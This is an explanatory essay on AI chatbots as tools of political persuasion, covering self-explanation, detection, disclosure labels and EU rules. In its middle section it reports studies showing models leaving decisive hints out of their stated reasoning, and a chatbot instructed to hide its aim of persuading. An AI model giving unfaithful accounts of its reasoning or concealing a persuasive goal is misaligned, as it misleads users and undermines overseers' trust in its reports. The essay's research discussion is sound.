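Secrecy alone can't support the warning, because if every failure to find an effect counts as a sign of how well hidden it is, no evidence could ever count against the warning. Ordinary campaigns also have little reason to hide a method that works, especially when their consultants could attract clients by advertising it. If AI conversations were winning elections by large margins, someone would probably be publicizing it with good data by now, though small effects are much harder to rule out.

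The attention problem is also different for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, some of them about politics, and nobody has to buy an advert to start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that this gives power to the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for. Chen and colleagues worry that outsiders could gain control of such a system and use it for mass persuasion. West's remarks to EPFL were about people who use a model and still have to find an audience, which a company that runs a popular chatbot already has.

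## Countermeasures: what West and the co-authors have suggested

West himself has proposed research that would ask language models why they say what they say to a particular person. In their paper, he and three co-authors also call on platforms in general terms to act, and suggest one specific measure, using LLMs to answer disinformation. West doesn't back a specific law or platform rule in any of his published remarks, but he may have gone further in two April 2024 interviews that broadcasters list only by title. Other researchers have since found that telling people they are talking to an AI does little or nothing to reduce persuasion, though in one experiment telling them what the AI was trying to do cut it by half.

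### Asking a model to explain itself

In April 2024, West told EPFL that language models had shown signs of being able to reason about themselves, so he could imagine asking one to explain "why it is saying a precise thing to a particular person". He didn't describe a method. The EPFL AI Center's notes for his 2026 podcast mention a need for "machine psychology", which sounds like the same interest, but they don't define the term.

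Salvi told PsyPost, for example, that in debates about a universal basic income, GPT-4 presented the policy to Republicans as a tool for growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. If a researcher asked GPT-4 why it had brought up growth, it might answer that its opponent was a Republican. That explanation would be plausible but might not be true, because GPT-4 writes explanations the way it writes everything else, by generating text that fits the question.

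Researchers can test whether a model tailors its arguments to an opponent's party affiliation without relying on the model's own explanation. They repeat the same debate many times, because the model's answers vary, and change only the party affiliation. If the model brings up growth in 80 of 100 debates with Republicans and 30 of 100 with Democrats, party affiliation affects its argument. If the model's explanation cites the opponent's age instead, but changing the age makes no difference, the explanation is wrong.

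Models have done badly in tests of this kind. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. A model that leaves out a hint that decided its answer could also leave out someone's ethnicity, though both models are now old and the test used exam questions rather than political arguments.

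Asking a persuasive model to justify itself may also produce more persuasion. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged it, the more strongly it defended its original answer. Some researchers avoid this problem by decoding a network's internal representations to learn what information it contains and uses, as the computer scientist David Bau discusses in an interview with Mounk.

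West's idea doesn't help the target of a secret campaign, who can't rerun the conversation with a different profile and has no reason to believe what a bot says about itself. It also can't show whether the growth argument worked, because that would require randomly assigning Republicans to hear one argument or the other. The idea is most useful to AI companies and outside auditors who want to know whether a model treats people differently, and even they should trust the reruns more than the model's answers about its own behavior.

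### What the four researchers ask for

Both versions of the paper ask online platforms and social media to "seriously consider" the threat and to do more against the spread of AI-driven persuasion. The only specific measure either version suggests is AI-written replies. Neither specifies whether platforms should limit automated accounts, label them or restrict targeting.

Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management scholar, told Science Media Centre Spain that the authors want platforms and regulators to find out where people use language models for persuasion on sensitive matters, monitor that use and restrict it if necessary. But the paper's discussion addresses platforms and researchers, not regulators.

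The suggestions for researchers are more concrete. Salvi and colleagues suggest repeating the debates with new models to track how persuasive they become, and extending the method to negotiation and conflict resolution. They also want to know what happens when people learn at the start who their opponent is, and how the AI compares with expert debaters and campaigners. Hackenburg and colleagues have since compared AI with experts.

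Salvi told PsyPost that one-on-one influence by AI is hard to trace, "even harder to regulate" and nearly impossible to debunk as it happens. He would also like to use persuasive AI for good, for example to help people exercise more or eat less meat.

### Answering disinformation with AI

The paper's specific suggestion is to have LLMs write "similarly personalized counternarratives" for bystanders who might believe a deceptive post. Gallotti repeated the idea in FBK's announcement and said his institute was pursuing it in a project called AI4TRUST.

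Such a system would have to find a misleading post, identify the claim, gather evidence against it and write a reply that suits the reader. There is good evidence that LLMs can do the last part. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about 20%. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of these conversations and found that removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Cutting the AI's side from 1,226 words to 588 made no detectable difference, but 588 words is still very long for a reply on social media.

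The people in these studies had agreed to talk to an AI about their beliefs. A bystander scrolling past a post hasn't said anything yet, and a public reply looks the same to everyone. To personalise it, a platform would have to microtarget users by showing each a different reply based on what it knows about them. There is little reason to do so, since personal data added so little in the Science study. One public reply with accurate facts would probably work about as well, without needing anyone's profile.

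The facts have to be accurate. Even the shortened conversations contained about 18 claims each, so if one in twenty were false, the average conversation would include nearly one false claim. The benefits may be narrow. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that the conversations didn't make people lastingly better at spotting false claims on their own, so each new rumour would need its own reply.

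Propagandists can use the same technique. LLMs can move people towards conspiracy theories as effectively as they debunk them, according to the announcement of *AI Safety Thursday*, a talk by Matthew Kowal and Jasper Timm. But a platform has one big advantage over a propagandist, because it can put its reply directly under the post, where the readers already are.

If the platform used undisclosed bots to do this, it would be doing what West warns about. It probably doesn't need to hide them, because the conversations worked whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

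### Why detection falls short

A platform has to find AI-written propaganda before it can label or remove it. West told EPFL that the numbers his group gets from AI detection tools will typically "vastly underestimate what's really going on". Earlier in the interview, he gave the example of his lab's estimate that LLMs had helped write at least 16% of the reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference. Horvát gave a similar figure, at least 13%, for biomedical papers, from a study that identified close to 500 words that indicate LLM use.

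Both figures are minimums. Detectors look for wording typical of language models, and a reviewer who rewrites the model's draft removes much of it. Users also have good reason to set these tools cautiously, because a false accusation can do more harm than a missed case. Suppose a tool catches 60% of AI-assisted reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If reviewers used AI for 25% of reviews, the tool would flag about 16% of all reviews, 15% correctly and 0.75% wrongly.

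Because the tool wrongly flags some human-written reviews, it can also overcount. At the same error rates, it would flag 1.6% of reviews if reviewers used AI for only 1%. So West is probably right where AI text is common, but not everywhere. The results for conference reviews also may not carry over to propaganda. Social media posts are much shorter, so a detector has less text to analyse, and a propagandist has more reason than a reviewer to remove the tell-tale words.

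People can't reliably detect AI either. In the debate experiment, about three in four of those who faced GPT-4 said afterwards that their opponent was an AI, but so did 48% of those who faced a human. If someone with these error rates judged the accounts on a forum where 5% were bots, about 92% of the accounts they called bots would be human. Participants also tended to take easy-to-read text for human writing, and anyone can ask a model to write simply.

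### Whether labels reduce persuasion

In the debate experiment, people who believed their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view than people who believed they were debating a human (95% interval: 3.0% to 83.3%).

The researchers asked about the opponent only after the debate, so the cause could run in either direction. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have been persuaded by unusually good arguments and then concluded that they must have been talking to an AI. Salvi and colleagues say they can't tell which. They found that believing the opponent was an AI explains little of GPT-4's advantage, since accounting for this belief only lowers the 81.2% increase in odds to 70.2%.

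To settle the question, an experiment has to vary what people believe about their partner while an AI writes every reply. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that did this. Tomaino and a co-author told some participants they were talking to a chatbot and others they were talking to a person, but everyone talked to an LLM, which argued against their initial view on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed, so they may have seen little point in arguing.

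This suggests that a label could make a chatbot slightly more persuasive. But people care much less about when to exercise than about how to vote, and the comparison was with people who believed their partner was human, not with people who saw no label.

Experiments on policy questions mostly find that AI labels make little difference to how persuasive a message is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o and told them that an AI had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about who wrote it. The message moved support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier work, cites an experiment in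 which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when a label credited them to AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults chat about a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side, and varied only what people saw on the screen:

| What people saw | Average shift (points out of 100) |
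|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label may have failed because it gave people no new information. In each of the three groups, 98% or 99% knew they had talked to a chatbot. West worries more about people who don't know, and the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues comes closer to that situation. Without a label, only 31% of their participants thought an AI had written the message. With an AI label, nearly everyone thought so, but the message was just as persuasive.

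Revealing the purpose is much more promising. It also answers West's question about why a model is saying something to a particular person, and the operator's actual instructions are more reliable than the model's own account. But those instructions included an order to hide the goal of persuading, which would make most people suspicious, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of that order from the effect of the rest. *Just the Facts* found no clear drop in persuasion when people learned that the AI would try to persuade them, although its margin of error is just wide enough to include a halving. The disclosure also depends on an honest operator, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audit.

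### The European rules

Two European Union rules cover parts of West's concern, though he proposed neither. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. This addresses the fear of mistaking a machine for a person, but probably does little to make the machine less persuasive. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers political advertising, including microtargeting. Political adverts must carry a label and name their sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to target them, recipients must also be told the main criteria and the reasoning behind the selection. That is closer to the disclosure that worked, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots. A campaign chatbot can therefore disclose that it is an AI, as Article 50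 requires, without revealing that it has been instructed to change the voter's mind.
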